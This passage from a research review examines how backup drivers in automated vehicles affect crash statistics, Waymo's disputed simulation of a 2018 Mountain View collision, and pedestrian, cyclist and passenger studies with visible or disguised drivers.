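A crash in California in October 2018 involved both a backup driver's mistake and a disputed replay. According to Waymo's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2018), one of its cars was driving itself at about 21 mph in the middle lane of El Camino Real in Mountain View when a car on its left began moving into its lane to get round a truck. The backup driver took over "out of an abundance of caution" and steered towards the right lane. A motorcyclist travelling at about 28 mph had just entered that lane to overtake, and the right rear corner of the Waymo car collided with the motorcycle. The rider went to hospital.

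Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, wrote in *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) that the driver had not seen the motorcyclist but the software had been tracking both vehicles. In Waymo's simulation, the software slowed the car, moved it slightly within its lane and avoided a collision. The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Spins Tragedy Into Triumph for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) responded to this conclusion with "Of course it would have."

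Waymo's claim is plausible, because a car that stayed in its lane would have left the motorcyclist's lane clear. The merging car's behavior is harder to judge, because its driver moved over while the Waymo car was making room and might have acted differently if the Waymo car had stayed in its lane. Krafcik's account gives neither the simulated distance between the two cars nor the other driver's assumed reaction, so readers cannot check the result.

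In the formula, this crash belongs to *a*, the crashes that backup drivers cause. Waymo's report to the state listed the car as in conventional mode because the driver had already taken over. An analysis limited to crashes with the automation switched on, such as IIHS's later study, would leave out crashes like this one.

The broader objection is that a developer has a stake in the answer and owns the software, the recordings and usually the simulator. Waymo's models of human behaviour are proprietary, so outsiders cannot rerun its cases with different assumptions. In 2018, Waymo cleared its software on the basis of its own replay, leaving the backup driver with the blame.

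Waymo has a fair reply to part of this. Its 2020 paper disclosed 29 simulated contacts that outsiders could not have known about, including five that would have set off an airbag. The company also checks its simulator against real vehicles. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes closed-course tests of whether, for example, the real car brakes as the simulated one does. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Waymo compares simulated and test-track results for the same software each time it prepares to start driverless operation in a new domain.

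These checks give more reason to believe that the simulated car moves like a real one, but they cannot show how the driver of the merging car in Mountain View would have reacted. An independent laboratory could test that part of the replay by rerunning a sample of takeovers with several behaviour models and reporting how often the outcome changed. To make this possible, companies would have to share detailed recordings, which they have generally resisted doing.

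### What driverless miles add

When nobody is in the driver's seat, *h* and *a* drop out of the formula and the crash record measures *r* directly. Remote staff may still advise the vehicle, but they do not brake for it. Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, and its data page compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo, driverless | Human benchmark |
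|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Waymo analysed its own record here too, but it publishes its mileage and a list of its crashes, so others can repeat the calculation. IIHS did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. The reduction in all police-reportable crashes was 68% overall, 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles, its crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

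That is much stronger evidence than any supervised record, but it has limits. Waymo's injury benchmark includes an estimate that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. The airbag and serious-injury benchmarks have no such correction, which probably makes human drivers look a little safer than they are. The human figures are not adjusted for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The comparison leaves out freeways, and the mileage is still too small to compare fatal crashes separately. Waymo also combines years of software versions, so the average may not describe the current one. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

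Waymo also chose where and when to remove its drivers, so its driverless miles come from places where it already trusted the software. Those miles don't measure how the same cars would perform without a backup driver in a city where they still need supervision.

Comparing supervised and driverless crash rates might show how much the backup driver contributes, but it requires mileage for both. Of the 89 Waymo crashes that IIHS judged serious enough to report to the police, 64 happened in driverless operation and 25 under supervision. IIHS could not calculate a rate for the supervised crashes because the federal crash reports omit mileage and Waymo voluntarily reports only its driverless miles.

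*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) combined mileage from several public sources for San Francisco and found that supervised cars crashed about as often as human drivers. It suggests that the supervised fleets included both immature and mature systems. A supervised fleet that includes prototypes can have more crashes than a driverless one even if its backup drivers prevent most potential crashes. A fair comparison would need the same software on the same streets, with and without a backup driver.

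Researchers who lack mileage data can still study what share of crashes each type makes up. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for every company that reports to the federal regulator, though it doesn't estimate crash rates. It includes only driverless crashes, which is sensible because backup drivers changed the mix of crash types so much in Waymo's 2019 data.

Driverless crash records could also help check whether replays are accurate. Waymo's supervised miles around Phoenix in 2019, with the simulated crashes added, implied 1.15 crashes with an airbag deployment per million miles. Its driverless cars there have since averaged 0.30. The software may have improved, the replay may have been too pessimistic, or both. It is impossible to tell from these figures because Waymo has since changed its vehicles, software and service area. A developer could test replay accuracy more cleanly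 by predicting one software release's crash rate from its supervised miles, publishing the prediction, and then comparing it with the same release's driverless record on the same streets.

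## Does a person in the driver's seat change how pedestrians and cyclists behave?

Researchers who study how people respond to driverless cars often have to put someone in the driver's seat. Pedestrians may then respond to that person as well as to the car. They may look for eye contact or assume that the person is driving.

A backup driver can also influence participants without being seen. Researchers may programme the car to drive gently so that the driver has time to react, and participants then never encounter a car that frightens them.

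### The Alcalá crosswalk experiment

In the 2024 journal version of their study, Izquierdo and colleagues give ethical reasons, as well as legal and safety ones, for keeping a backup driver in their automated car. The software could drive the route at Level 4, but the team tested it as a Level 3 system, with a person ready to take over.

The team recruited 34 people from university staff, friends, relatives and others, and lost two to technical problems. The remaining 18 men and 14 women were 39.7 years old on average. They took part in pairs, with one crossing the road while the other rode in the car, and then swapped roles.

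Each pedestrian stood with their back to the road until a member of staff told them to turn round and walk to the crosswalk. Parked cars and plants blocked their view of the approaching car until they had taken two or three steps. On the first run, the car drove past. On the next four runs, which were in random order, it braked early or late, with the light strip on its bumper either working or switched off.

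The car stopped in all four of these runs, even if the pedestrian stayed on the kerb, because its distance from the crosswalk triggered the brakes. The researchers did not tell participants this because they wanted the crossing to feel risky. After each run, pedestrians rated from 1 to 7 how confident they had been that the car would stop for them. The averages below are calculated from the published counts of each answer.

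| Run | Average confidence | People who answered 6 or 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Early braking, no light | 5.3 | 15 of 32 |
| Late braking, no light | 4.7 | 10 of 32 |
| Early braking, with light | 6.2 | 26 of 32 |
| Late braking, with light | 5.3 | 17 of 32 |

Early braking and the light each made people more confident. The researchers also recorded how far away the car was when the pedestrian stepped into its lane. When the car braked early, people stepped out sooner if the light was on. When it braked late, people said the light made them more confident, but it had no significant effect on when they stepped out. Izquierdo and colleagues conclude that the car's movement influences people more than the light does when they sense real danger.

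*Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios* reports the same pattern for 18 participants at this crosswalk. They also spent less time looking at the car when the light was on. The study also repeated the experiment in virtual reality.

### What hiding the driver can and cannot rule out

The backup driver sat behind the sun visor, so pedestrians could not make eye contact or read the driver's face. This was a useful precaution because, in the run the researchers describe in detail, the pedestrian entered the lane when the car was 8 metres away, close enough to see a face through a windscreen in good light.

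Participants still knew that the driver was there. The researchers told them that the driver was present only to meet legal requirements and would not intervene "unless critical and imminent damage" threatened. This was a sensible way to discourage participants from relying on the driver, but it also meant they knew that somebody would try to brake if the car was about to hit them, an assurance that people do not have when they step in front of an empty car.

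The driver was hidden in the same way in every run, so the driver's presence alone cannot explain why people crossed sooner when the car braked early. Pedestrians might still all have waited longer if they had believed the car was empty. The driver's presence could also have changed the size of the light's effect, if people who trust a human to step in pay less attention to a light.

The exchange of roles offers a little evidence on this. Half the participants rode in the car first, where they sat beside the backup driver and watched him or her do nothing. They then crossed the road at much the same distances as people who had not yet been in the car. Seeing the driver sit idle apparently made little difference, although a comparison between groups of about 16 people could detect only a large effect.

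Many participants also knew the team or worked at the university, so they could reasonably assume that the researchers would not let a car hit them, regardless of who was in it.

### Making the driver disappear

Some researchers avoid the problem by disguising the driver as a car seat. Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues did this at Stanford University for *Ghost Driver* (2016) because California did not then allow cars on public streets without a human operator in the driver's seat. Their driver wore a shell of wire mesh and papier-mâché under an ordinary seat cover, looked out through thin black fabric and held the bottom of the steering wheel. The team added fake sensors to the car and labelled it "Stanford Autonomous Car".

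Passers-by did not know they were in an experiment, and nobody had told them about a backup driver. Cameras recorded 67 people meeting the car, 49 at the exit of a car park and 18 at a traffic circle busy with cyclists. Of the 30 people interviewed afterwards, 24 had noticed that there was no driver and 26 thought the car was driving itself.

Nearly everyone crossed in front of the car as usual, and only two of the 67 people clearly walked around it to avoid doing so. Both did this on the second day, when the driver approached faster, stopped later and briefly started moving again as people were about to cross. The two looked for a driver to sort out the confusion, and others stopped or slowed down when the car moved again.

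The study is good evidence that people can cope with an empty driver's seat at a quiet crossing. It is weaker evidence that the empty seat made no difference, because the researchers judged from video that people crossed normally, without sending the same car past with a visible driver for comparison. They also note that a Silicon Valley campus may have unusually many people who are comfortable with automation.

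In *On face value*, Large, Harvey and colleagues (2025) used the same disguise on a larger scale at the University of Nottingham. They analysed video of 520 pedestrians at four crossing points and received 64 survey responses. When asked what had mattered most in deciding whether to cross, people named the car's speed, distance or position on the road in 50 of 62 answers, and its external display in another 10. The display showed a face, a moving light or a written message, depending on the run.

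These answers support the view that people decide whether to cross by watching how a car moves, but nobody could have mentioned the driver's gaze because no driver was visible. When the researchers asked what a future automated vehicle or its occupants should communicate, 12 of 35 answers mentioned gestures or eye contact. *I, AV* (Large, Hallewell and colleagues, 2023), an earlier Nottingham study, found that some pedestrians gestured to the car, apparently to thank it or to show that they wanted to cross, although they could see nobody driving.

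The disguise also does not convince everyone. Only 33 of the 64 people in the 2025 survey were sure the car was driving itself, and 20 were unsure. A researcher operating the display sat in plain view in the back, which may have made some people suspicious.

### Changing who is in the seat

A better test of the driver's influence keeps the car the same and changes what people see behind the wheel. Rodríguez Palmeiro, Van der Kint and colleagues (2018), in *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*, did this on a closed road in Delft, the Netherlands. The man in the driver's seat either ignored the pedestrian or held up a newspaper while the passenger beside him secretly drove with a joystick. In some runs, the car also had a "self-driving" sign. In the comparison runs, the man drove normally and watched the road.

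The 24 participants saw 20 combinations of driver, sign, direction and stopping behaviour. The researchers measured the critical gap, the smallest gap in front of the car that a participant would accept for crossing. Neither this gap nor their reported stress differed significantly between the attentive driver and the others. Yet most participants said afterwards that the car's appearance had influenced them.

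Faas, Stange and Baumann found a similar difference between feelings and behaviour when 65 pedestrians actually crossed in front of an approaching car at a test site. The car had an attentive driver, a distracted driver or a tinted windscreen. Without an external display, people felt significantly less safe with the distracted driver or tinted windscreen than with the attentive driver. With a display, the driver's state made no significant difference to how safe they felt. The time at which they started to cross did not differ significantly between any of these conditions.

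In tests of external displays, pedestrians may already feel safe if they can see a backup driver watching the road, which leaves less for the display to improve. A researcher could then conclude that the display is of little use, even though it would reassure people in front of an empty car. Alcalá's hidden driver made this error less likely.

The driver appeared to matter much more in an older experiment by Lagström and Malmsten Lundgren, which Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues describe. It used a dummy steering wheel, so that the person who seemed to be driving could read a newspaper, use a phone or be absent. All 13 participants said they would cross after making eye contact with the driver, and most said they would not cross if the driver was inattentive or missing. However, this was a very small group saying what they would do, and the Delft study suggests that people can say a driver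 influenced them without accepting different gaps.

The experiments that found no difference in behaviour also have limits. A simple comparison of two conditions with 24 people has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the average effect is at least about 0.6 times its standard deviation across people. Suppose a missing driver delays people by a quarter of a second on average, with a standard deviation of half a second. An experiment of this size would miss the delay about one time in three. A car at 30 km/h travels about 2 metres in that time, which could matter in a close encounter.

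### Cyclists and the empty seat

Cyclists have less time than pedestrians to look into a car, since they move faster and must also watch the path. In *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews*, Berge, de Winter and colleagues (2024) asked 37 people to cycle a 530-metre route on the Delft campus while wearing eye-tracking glasses. On each lap, a Toyota Yaris approached from the left at about 10 km/h and stopped about 1.5 metres from the cycle path. The driver was visible on half the laps and disguised as a car seat on the others.

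For the first four laps, the researchers told participants only to cycle as usual. In interviews afterwards, 11 of the 37 mentioned that the driver had sometimes been missing, 19 mentioned a driver but no absence, and seven did not mention a driver. Unlike the Stanford car, this one had no stickers or imitation sensors to attract attention.

The researchers then told participants that the car could drive itself and asked them to call out, on each of four more laps, whether anyone was driving. Participants answered correctly in 127 of 136 passes (93%). They could evidently see into the car when they tried, but most had either not looked for a driver or not thought a missing driver worth mentioning.

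Looking for the driver changed how the cyclists rode. They looked at the car for 44.5% of the ten seconds before passing it, up from 27.4% on the first four laps. They also slowed down slightly more, with their lowest speed at 83.7% of their highest, compared with 86.4% before.

Participants slowed down whether or not the driver was there, so the change came from the task rather than from the empty seat. Part of it could also be due to practice or tiredness, because the two sessions always ran in the same order. Researchers who tell participants about a backup driver may lead them to search for one, and the search itself can alter their behaviour.

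Many of the cyclists said they felt safer with a driver in the car. As in the pedestrian studies, the driver's presence had a clearer effect on what people said than on what they did.

### When does the driver matter?

People probably decide when to cross based mostly on a car's speed and distance. A driver is often hard to see. *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (2019) used photographs of an approaching car in nine lighting conditions. According to Berge and colleagues, it found that people often could not tell whether anyone was driving, particularly in the dark or with glare on the windscreen. In another study they cite, 79% of participants correctly reported an empty driver's seat, but only 52% noticed the driver when there was one.

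People can also learn what they need to know from a car's movement before they are close enough to see a face. When the Alcalá car braked early, it had slowed from 30 to about 21 km/h by the time it was 20 metres from its stopping point. The cyclists in Delft mostly looked at the road in front of the car while it was more than 15 metres away, and at the car only when it was closer. If a pedestrian has already decided to cross by then, whoever is in the driver's seat has little effect on that decision.

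The evidence that the driver matters is strongest when the car's movement is hard to interpret. Berge and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Onkhar and colleagues in which a driver's eye contact affected people's intention to cross only if the car's motion was ambiguous. The two people who walked around the Stanford car looked for a driver after it had stopped and started again. A car that creeps forward is also ambiguous, because it could be about to stop or go. At that speed and distance, a pedestrian can usually see who is inside.

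Right of way probably matters too. The law sets out who should go first at a marked crosswalk, but road users may have to negotiate at a car park exit or on a narrow street. In another study that Berge and colleagues cite, cyclists relied more on gestures and signals from vehicles where traffic was less regulated.

The two positions may be compatible, because people seem to rely on a car's movement when it is clear and look to the driver when it is not. At a marked crosswalk where the car brakes early from 30 km/h, a visible backup driver will probably have little effect on when people cross, but may well affect how safe they say they felt. At a junction where cars edge forward and wait for each other, the same driver could change the behaviour researchers are trying to measure.

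A driver who looks at pedestrians may also affect them differently from one who only watches the road. A pedestrian who makes eye contact with a driver knows that someone has seen them, and staring at a driver can make the driver more likely to stop. Rothenbücher and colleagues point out that staring has no such effect on software. The car may not have detected a pedestrian even if the backup driver has seen them.

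### How a gentle car affects the results

Researchers often make their cars slow and predictable to protect participants and give the driver time to react. *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian-Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction* (2021) describes an experiment in a closed underground car park in Japan, with the driver hidden behind mirrored film. For participants' safety, the car never exceeded 8 km/h and averaged about 4 km/h, slower than most people walk. At that speed, a car 10 metres away takes about nine seconds to arrive.

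People have little reason to care who is driving a car that moves this slowly. One of the Delft cyclists said that the speed was so moderate that "this vehicle for sure won't hit me", even with no driver in sight. A driver is easier to see at low speed, but people also have less need of one to feel safe. An experiment at walking pace could therefore find that the driver has no effect, even if people would look anxiously for one in a faster car.

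At Nottingham, the disguised driver braked and accelerated gently, stayed within a 20 mph limit and gave way to every pedestrian who wanted to cross. Of the 43 survey respondents who had been waiting to cross, 37 said they trusted the car to stop. This is encouraging, but the driver had been instructed to stop for them.

The Alcalá car was faster, but its late braking was still mild. It was about a quarter as strong as hard braking on a dry road, although Izquierdo and colleagues call it "aggressive". Without the light, 21 of the 32 pedestrians rated this braking "adequate", 11 rated it "somewhat aggressive", and none chose "quite aggressive" or "too aggressive".

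A harsher test would have left the backup driver less than the 1.8 seconds available in the late-braking runs. The team had good reason not to try this with people on the crosswalk, so the results don't include the hardest encounters, in which pedestrians would have the most reason to look for a driver.

Repeated safe encounters can also make people more confident. After the Alcalá experiment, 24 of the 32 participants said they were more confident about meeting an automated car as a pedestrian, and only one was less confident. The car had just stopped for them in all four runs, with a person on board who would have braked in an emergency. The random order of the runs prevented this growing trust from favouring one type of braking, but it could still have raised confidence in every type.

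In the 2018 Delft study, the ethics committees did not let participants step onto the road, so they stepped forwards or backwards on the pavement to show whether they would cross. Misjudging a gap put them in no danger, so they may have taken less care to check whether the driver had seen them than if they had been crossing.

In the Alcalá study, the light led people to cross sooner when the car braked early, but not when it braked late. The team would have missed this difference if it had tested only early braking. Researchers who compare an occupied driver's seat with an empty one could likewise miss whether the driver's effect depends on braking if they only test a car that brakes early.

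## Does a backup driver change what passengers feel and report?

A passenger may spend an hour in a test vehicle with the backup driver, whereas a pedestrian encounters the vehicle for a few seconds. Passengers can talk to the driver, ask for help and see when the driver takes over. Most passenger studies use small shuttle buses, and researchers usually call the backup driver an operator or steward.

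### How a backup driver could affect passengers

The most obvious effect is reassurance. A passenger who doubts the software may still feel safe because somebody on board can stop the vehicle.

A backup driver can also protect passengers from one another. *Robots as Hosts in Autonomous Buses* (Axelsson, Vaddadi and colleagues, 2025) describes an ordinary bus driver as an authority figure who keeps order, answers questions and deals with the unexpected. In the trial, near Stockholm, passengers took two short rides on an automated bus, one with a robot as host and one with a voice assistant in the ceiling. In group interviews, they said they felt more secure with a human operator and doubted that a robot would have any authority over an aggressive passenger. The trial compared only the robot and the voice assistant, so the preference for a human is passengers' opinion rather than a measured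 difference.

Some passengers may give kinder answers if the person collecting the questionnaire has just driven them around. Others may become less trusting if the backup driver suddenly reaches for the controls, because it looks as if something has gone wrong. A needless intervention could therefore alarm passengers in a vehicle that was driving safely.

A calm, early takeover can have the opposite effect by sparing passengers a fault. *Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations* (2024) describes operators who learned the patterns in their shuttle's safety problems and took manual control beforehand. Their later passengers probably had a better ride than the software alone would have given.

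### Rides with a backup driver on board

Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2026), in *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction*, report eight German studies with 144 participants (the group sizes they list add up to 143). Two studies involved no automated ride; 11 people watched videos indoors and 18 rode bicycles. In the other six, 56 people rode in an EasyMile shuttle, in 30 km/h zones or on a campus, and 58 rode in an automated Audi in 50 km/h city traffic. German law required a backup driver in both vehicles. In the Audi, the participant sat in front, next to the driver.

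In the first shuttle study, 36 people took the same eight-minute ride, and half of them could see a display of the shuttle's driving data. Those with the display rated ease of use, enjoyment and sense of control higher, but their ratings of trust and perceived safety were not significantly higher. External displays can make pedestrians feel safer, but both groups in this study had a backup driver, whose presence may have limited how much safer the display could make passengers feel. With 18 people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

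Conversation with the backup driver may also have affected the breathing measurements. Ten people wore a breathing belt in the car, and the researchers looked for places on the route where several of them breathed fastest. The recorded driving scenes showed nothing of interest at some of these places, and the researchers suspected that participants had been talking to the driver. They therefore recorded voices in the final study, which had 32 passengers. Nearly all the breathing peaks in that study clustered at junctions, but one occurred where the car changed lanes unusually close to the kerb. None of the eight studies measured how the driver's presence affected passengers' feelings.

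Brain recordings also cannot show whether passengers are relaxed because of the shuttle or because of the person supervising it. *A Wizard-of-Oz Shuttle as an Experimental Platform for Research* (Dargahi Nobari, Motal and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by Prencipe and colleagues in which passengers wore headsets that recorded brain activity in a shuttle with a top speed of 25 km/h. The signals suggested that passengers were attentive and relaxed, with no elevated stress. In interviews, however, participants said they preferred to have an operator on board because it made them feel safer. Dargahi Nobari and colleagues infer that the results might differ without an operator, which is a fair caution, but the trial did not test this.

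*Autonomous Shuttle Operating on Highways and Gravel Roads in Rural America* (Mason, Carney and Gaspar, 2022) describes the fastest shuttle, which carried 85 people aged 65 or over on a 90-minute route in rural Iowa at 15 to 65 mph. Each trip carried one or two participants and three staff: a safety driver, a co-pilot and a researcher. Participants answered questions about automated vehicles before and after the ride, and rated their anxiety from 0 to 10 at nine places along the way.

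Anxiety was low on average, though the researchers had excluded people with an anxiety disorder who had recently had a panic attack. After the ride, participants trusted automated vehicles more, were less suspicious of them and considered them more reliable. Their intention to use one did not rise significantly after the researchers corrected for the number of questions tested.

The software drove 58% of the route in the first phase and 93% in the third. People in the later phases reported feeling safer, and Mason and colleagues suggest that the safety drivers' growing familiarity with the system may have contributed. But this difference in reported safety did not change significantly between the start and end of the ride, so it may partly reflect who took part in each phase.

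The researchers name the safety driver's presence as a likely influence and a limitation, but did not measure its effect. Their questionnaire defined an automated vehicle as one that "calls for the driver to take over when necessary", so the increase in trust applied explicitly to a vehicle with a driver. Participants also underestimated how much of the route the software had driven, possibly because they had seen the safety driver take over.

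The largest of these surveys covered free shuttle services in Norway, Finland, Estonia and Poland. Bellone, Ismailogullari and colleagues (2021), in *A cross-country comparison of user experience of public autonomous transport*, collected 837 responses from among more than 15,000 passengers. The shuttles, made by EasyMile or Navya, averaged 7 to 8 km/h and always had a safety driver on board. Passengers rated their safety in traffic and their personal security from 1 to 7.

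| City | Responses | Average rating for traffic safety | Average rating for personal security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gdansk | 385 | 6.60 | 6.62 |
| Helsinki | 246 | 6.02 | 6.20 |
| Tallinn | 152 | 6.06 | 6.33 |
| Kongsberg | 54 | 5.62 | 5.80 |

Bellone and colleagues defined personal security as how secure people feel when travelling with other passengers and no human driver. Since a safety driver was always there, passengers had to imagine travelling without one or rate the ride they were on. The researchers acknowledge that the driver may have affected the answers, and they included the question as a baseline for later trials without a safety driver. It is a poor baseline, because a later drop in the ratings could come from removing the driver or from passengers understanding the question differently.

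The safety drivers were also responsible for collecting the responses. In Gdansk, passengers filled in a paper form during or after the ride, and the driver could help them with it. Gdansk had the highest ratings, and passengers may have been polite because of the driver's involvement. But its route was also short and quiet, while Kongsberg's was more than twice as long and ran partly along pedestrian paths, so the survey cannot show whether politeness affected the ratings.

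### What people say they would choose

People often say they want a human on board, but their answers depend heavily on who they are and how researchers ask. Bellone and colleagues cite a survey by Dong and colleagues of roughly 900 students and staff at a university in Philadelphia. More than two-thirds were willing to use a driverless bus with an operator on board, but only 13% would use one without an operator.

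In the four-country survey, by contrast, most respondents in every city said they would ride without an operator. They had just ridden a slow, free shuttle, which may have reassured them. They had also chosen to board it and to answer the survey, so many probably already had a favourable view of the technology.

*Taking the self-driving bus* found the opposite preference. Its 282 respondents from the Netherlands and Germany chose between hypothetical trips on self-driving and ordinary buses, and a human steward on board made the self-driving bus less popular. Perhaps some respondents took the steward as a sign that the bus was not ready. This result is a good reason not to assume that everyone wants a backup driver, although nobody had to board the bus they chose.

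Americans are mostly sceptical of driverless taxis. In a YouGov poll of 1,002 adults in August 2025, 78% said they would choose a taxi with a human driver and 9% a driverless one if cost and convenience were equal. In a later poll, 81% thought Tesla should not be allowed to offer robotaxi rides without a safety monitor on board (Techyes, 2026). The pollsters had shown respondents Tesla's crash record next to Waymo's, which may have influenced their answers.

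A stated preference like this does not show how much a backup driver changes a passenger's experience, because someone may prefer to have one and still feel comfortable riding without one.

### Rides without a visible backup driver

In the three studies below, researchers removed or disguised the backup driver but did not include comparison rides with a visible one. The studies can show whether people feel safe without a visible backup driver, but not how much safer they would have felt with one.

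For *Passenger opinions of the perceived safety and interaction with automated shuttles* (Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues, 2020), 119 people rode an EasyMile shuttle around an office campus in Berlin at an average of 10 km/h. The researchers introduced the steward to them as a person taking notes. On a scale from 1 (not at all worried) to 6 (extremely worried), participants' worry averaged 1.68 about their own safety and 2.57 about other road users. Many said they felt safe because the shuttle was so slow.

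Participants therefore did not need a visible backup driver to feel safe at this speed. Nordhoff and colleagues argue that visible operators may have inflated how safe passengers felt in earlier studies. That is plausible, but a visible driver probably matters less to passengers, as to pedestrians, when the vehicle is this slow. The disguise may also have been imperfect, because the steward had to steer the shuttle manually around obstacles such as parked cars.

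In the Berlin study, passengers pressed the emergency stop button on 28 of the 62 rides. They said they wanted to see how the shuttle would react, and the interviewer had told them they could press it. The researchers suggest that passengers may have felt partly responsible for the shuttle because they saw nobody supervising it. The study had no rides with a visible steward, so it is impossible to tell whether this feeling or the interviewer's permission mattered more.

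Luger-Bazinger, Zankl and colleagues (2021), in *Factors Influencing and Contributing to Perceived Safety of Passengers*, went further and left out the steward. Austrian rules required one on public roads, so they used a closed track near Salzburg. Sixteen people, 13 of them men, took 90-second rides in an EasyMile shuttle. They rode once alone and once with an actor who played loud music, sat too close and waved his arms. On another ride, the shuttle stopped without warning for several minutes.

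After every ride, all the participants said they felt "safe" or "very safe". On the ride with the actor, only 16% of their comments about what affected their sense of safety were about him. At least one participant had realised that he was acting, and all of them knew that a control room was supervising the rides and that they could stop the shuttle themselves.

The participants still wanted to be able to reach a human. All of them would want to contact the control room after an unexpected stop, 11 in an emergency or if another passenger harassed them, and only five for general information about the route. A remote employee might therefore provide some of the reassurance that a backup driver does, though Luger-Bazinger and colleagues did not compare the two.

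For *Exploring User Needs in Fully Driverless Robotaxis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) recruited 30 people aged 18 to 36 who had never been in a robotaxi. Each took a 40-minute ride through real traffic in Guangzhou, China, in a commercial robotaxi operated by Pony.ai, with nobody in the driver's seat. They said what they were thinking as they rode and rated their trust in the car from 1 to 7 every two minutes.

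Trust rose over the ride for 11 people, fell for one, stayed constant for two and went up and down for the other 16. Wang and colleagues conclude that trust generally increased, which is generous, since more than half showed no steady trend. Participants usually attributed rises in trust to the car's smooth, cautious driving, and falls to something they found confusing or unsafe, such as an odd lane change.

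This is the best of the three studies for judging how people respond to driverless service at ordinary city speeds. However, one experimenter sat in the front passenger seat and another sat beside participants in the back. Neither was there to drive, but two calm researchers who had presumably taken such rides before might have reassured a nervous participant.

### What carries over to driverless service

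People who already use driverless taxis have the most relevant experience, but they are few and not typical. According to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026), more than nine in ten US adults had never ridden in one by February 2026, and 71% would be uncomfortable doing so.

The research firm J.D. Power surveyed robotaxi riders across the United States. ITS Digest reports that 47% said a ride had increased their trust and 51% said it had maintained their already high trust. According to FI Magazine, 2% lost trust. Among people who had not ridden in a robotaxi, 27% were comfortable sharing the road with one.

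The riders were early adopters, so much of the gap between them and other people may have existed before they took a ride. Suppose a fifth of a city's residents would rate their trust in robotaxis at 6 out of 7, and the rest at 3. If only the first group takes robotaxis, riders average 6 while the whole city averages 3.6. The 47% who gained trust are better evidence that a driverless ride can reassure people, because selection alone would not explain a change in the same person. But people who avoid robotaxis might not react the same way.

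High trust in a supervised shuttle is also weak evidence that passengers would trust a driverless one, because some of it may be trust in the backup driver. Trust increased in Iowa, for instance, but that could be because passengers learned how well the software drove or because they spent 90 minutes with a competent person at the wheel. A company that removed the driver would lose only the second source of trust.

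Comments about how a vehicle moves probably carry over better to driverless vehicles. Passengers praised smooth driving in Salzburg and Guangzhou, where nobody was at the controls, and passengers on the supervised shuttles in Helsinki and Kongsberg complained of hard braking. A developer can use such complaints to improve the software even if a backup driver was on board. A lack of complaints is less informative, because the driver may have taken over before the software did anything unpleasant.

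Passengers may also judge mistakes differently when there is no driver. *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025) describes interviews with blind and partially sighted people, who already have to trust drivers they cannot see. One said that an unseen driver "might as well be driverless". When a human driver behaves badly, passengers can blame that individual, but the researchers warn that after an unexplained manoeuvre in a driverless vehicle, passengers may lose trust in the vehicle as a whole. If so, trust built in supervised rides could be easier to lose than the questionnaires suggest.

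Findings on personal security are the hardest to transfer from robotaxis to buses, because robotaxi passengers usually ride alone or with people they know, whereas bus passengers share a small space with strangers. Bellone and colleagues cite a Finnish study by Salonen in which passengers on a driverless shuttle felt safer in traffic than on an ordinary bus but less secure on board. A good record with robotaxi riders is therefore weak evidence of whether people would take a driverless bus late at night. The Salzburg trial with an actor is the closest test of this, but the actor was harmless and the trial took place on a track with a control room nearby.

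## How can a study limit the backup driver's effect on its results?

Researchers who cannot leave the driver's seat empty can hide the backup driver, or at least have them behave the same way in every run. Each measure makes the study less realistic, reduces the safety margin or adds work. According to *Peeking Ahead of the Field Study* (2026), a paper on planning such experiments, field studies often need several observers on site, rehearsals and long testing periods, and a problem during the main experiment can ruin much of the data. It makes sense to deal first with whatever is most likely to affect the results, such as a visible face in a study of eye contact.

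### Hiding the driver, or explaining the driver

A hidden driver cannot exchange glances with a pedestrian, but the disguise can make driving harder. The driver in Berge and colleagues' seat costume could hold only the lower part of the steering wheel, which makes swerving harder. *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian-Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction* describes a neater arrangement. In Japan, where drivers sit on the right, the researchers used a left-hand-drive Toyota Prius. The real driver sat on the left behind mirrored film, and a dummy steering wheel on the right made the seat there look like an empty driver's seat.

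Disguising the driver works only if people believe that the car is driving itself. In earlier hidden-driver studies that Berge and colleagues list, between 40% and 100% of participants believed this. Suppose that believing a car is empty makes pedestrians 10 percentage points less likely to cross. If only 40% of them believe it, the average falls by 4 points, which a small study could easily miss. Analysing only the believers doesn't solve this, because they may be more trusting or less observant than those who see through the disguise.

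Alternatively, a study can tell participants about the driver. Izquierdo and colleagues gave every participant the same explanation, so that no group heard a more reassuring version. They also used questionnaires before and after the experiment to check that participants understood they had met an automated vehicle. Such a check takes a few minutes, but the explanation has a larger drawback, because participants then know that somebody on board can brake.

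Passengers who know about the driver may also hold back criticism. *Development and evaluation of passenger assistance system concepts to reduce passenger discomfort* describes a simulator study in which passengers rated situations while sitting with a human driver. The researchers put the questions in a folder so that the driver could not see the answers. This precaution takes almost no effort and would have suited the shuttle survey in Gdansk, where the safety driver could help passengers fill in the form.

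### Making every run alike

If the driver is visible, researchers can at least keep the driver's posture and gaze the same in every run. In Delft, the visible driver always held the top of the steering wheel and looked straight at the cyclist. This made the runs consistent, but the study then compared an empty seat only with an attentive driver who was looking at the cyclist. A driver who watches the road might have a different effect. A fixed gaze also leaves the driver less able to look for other hazards, so it is safest where nobody else can enter the road.

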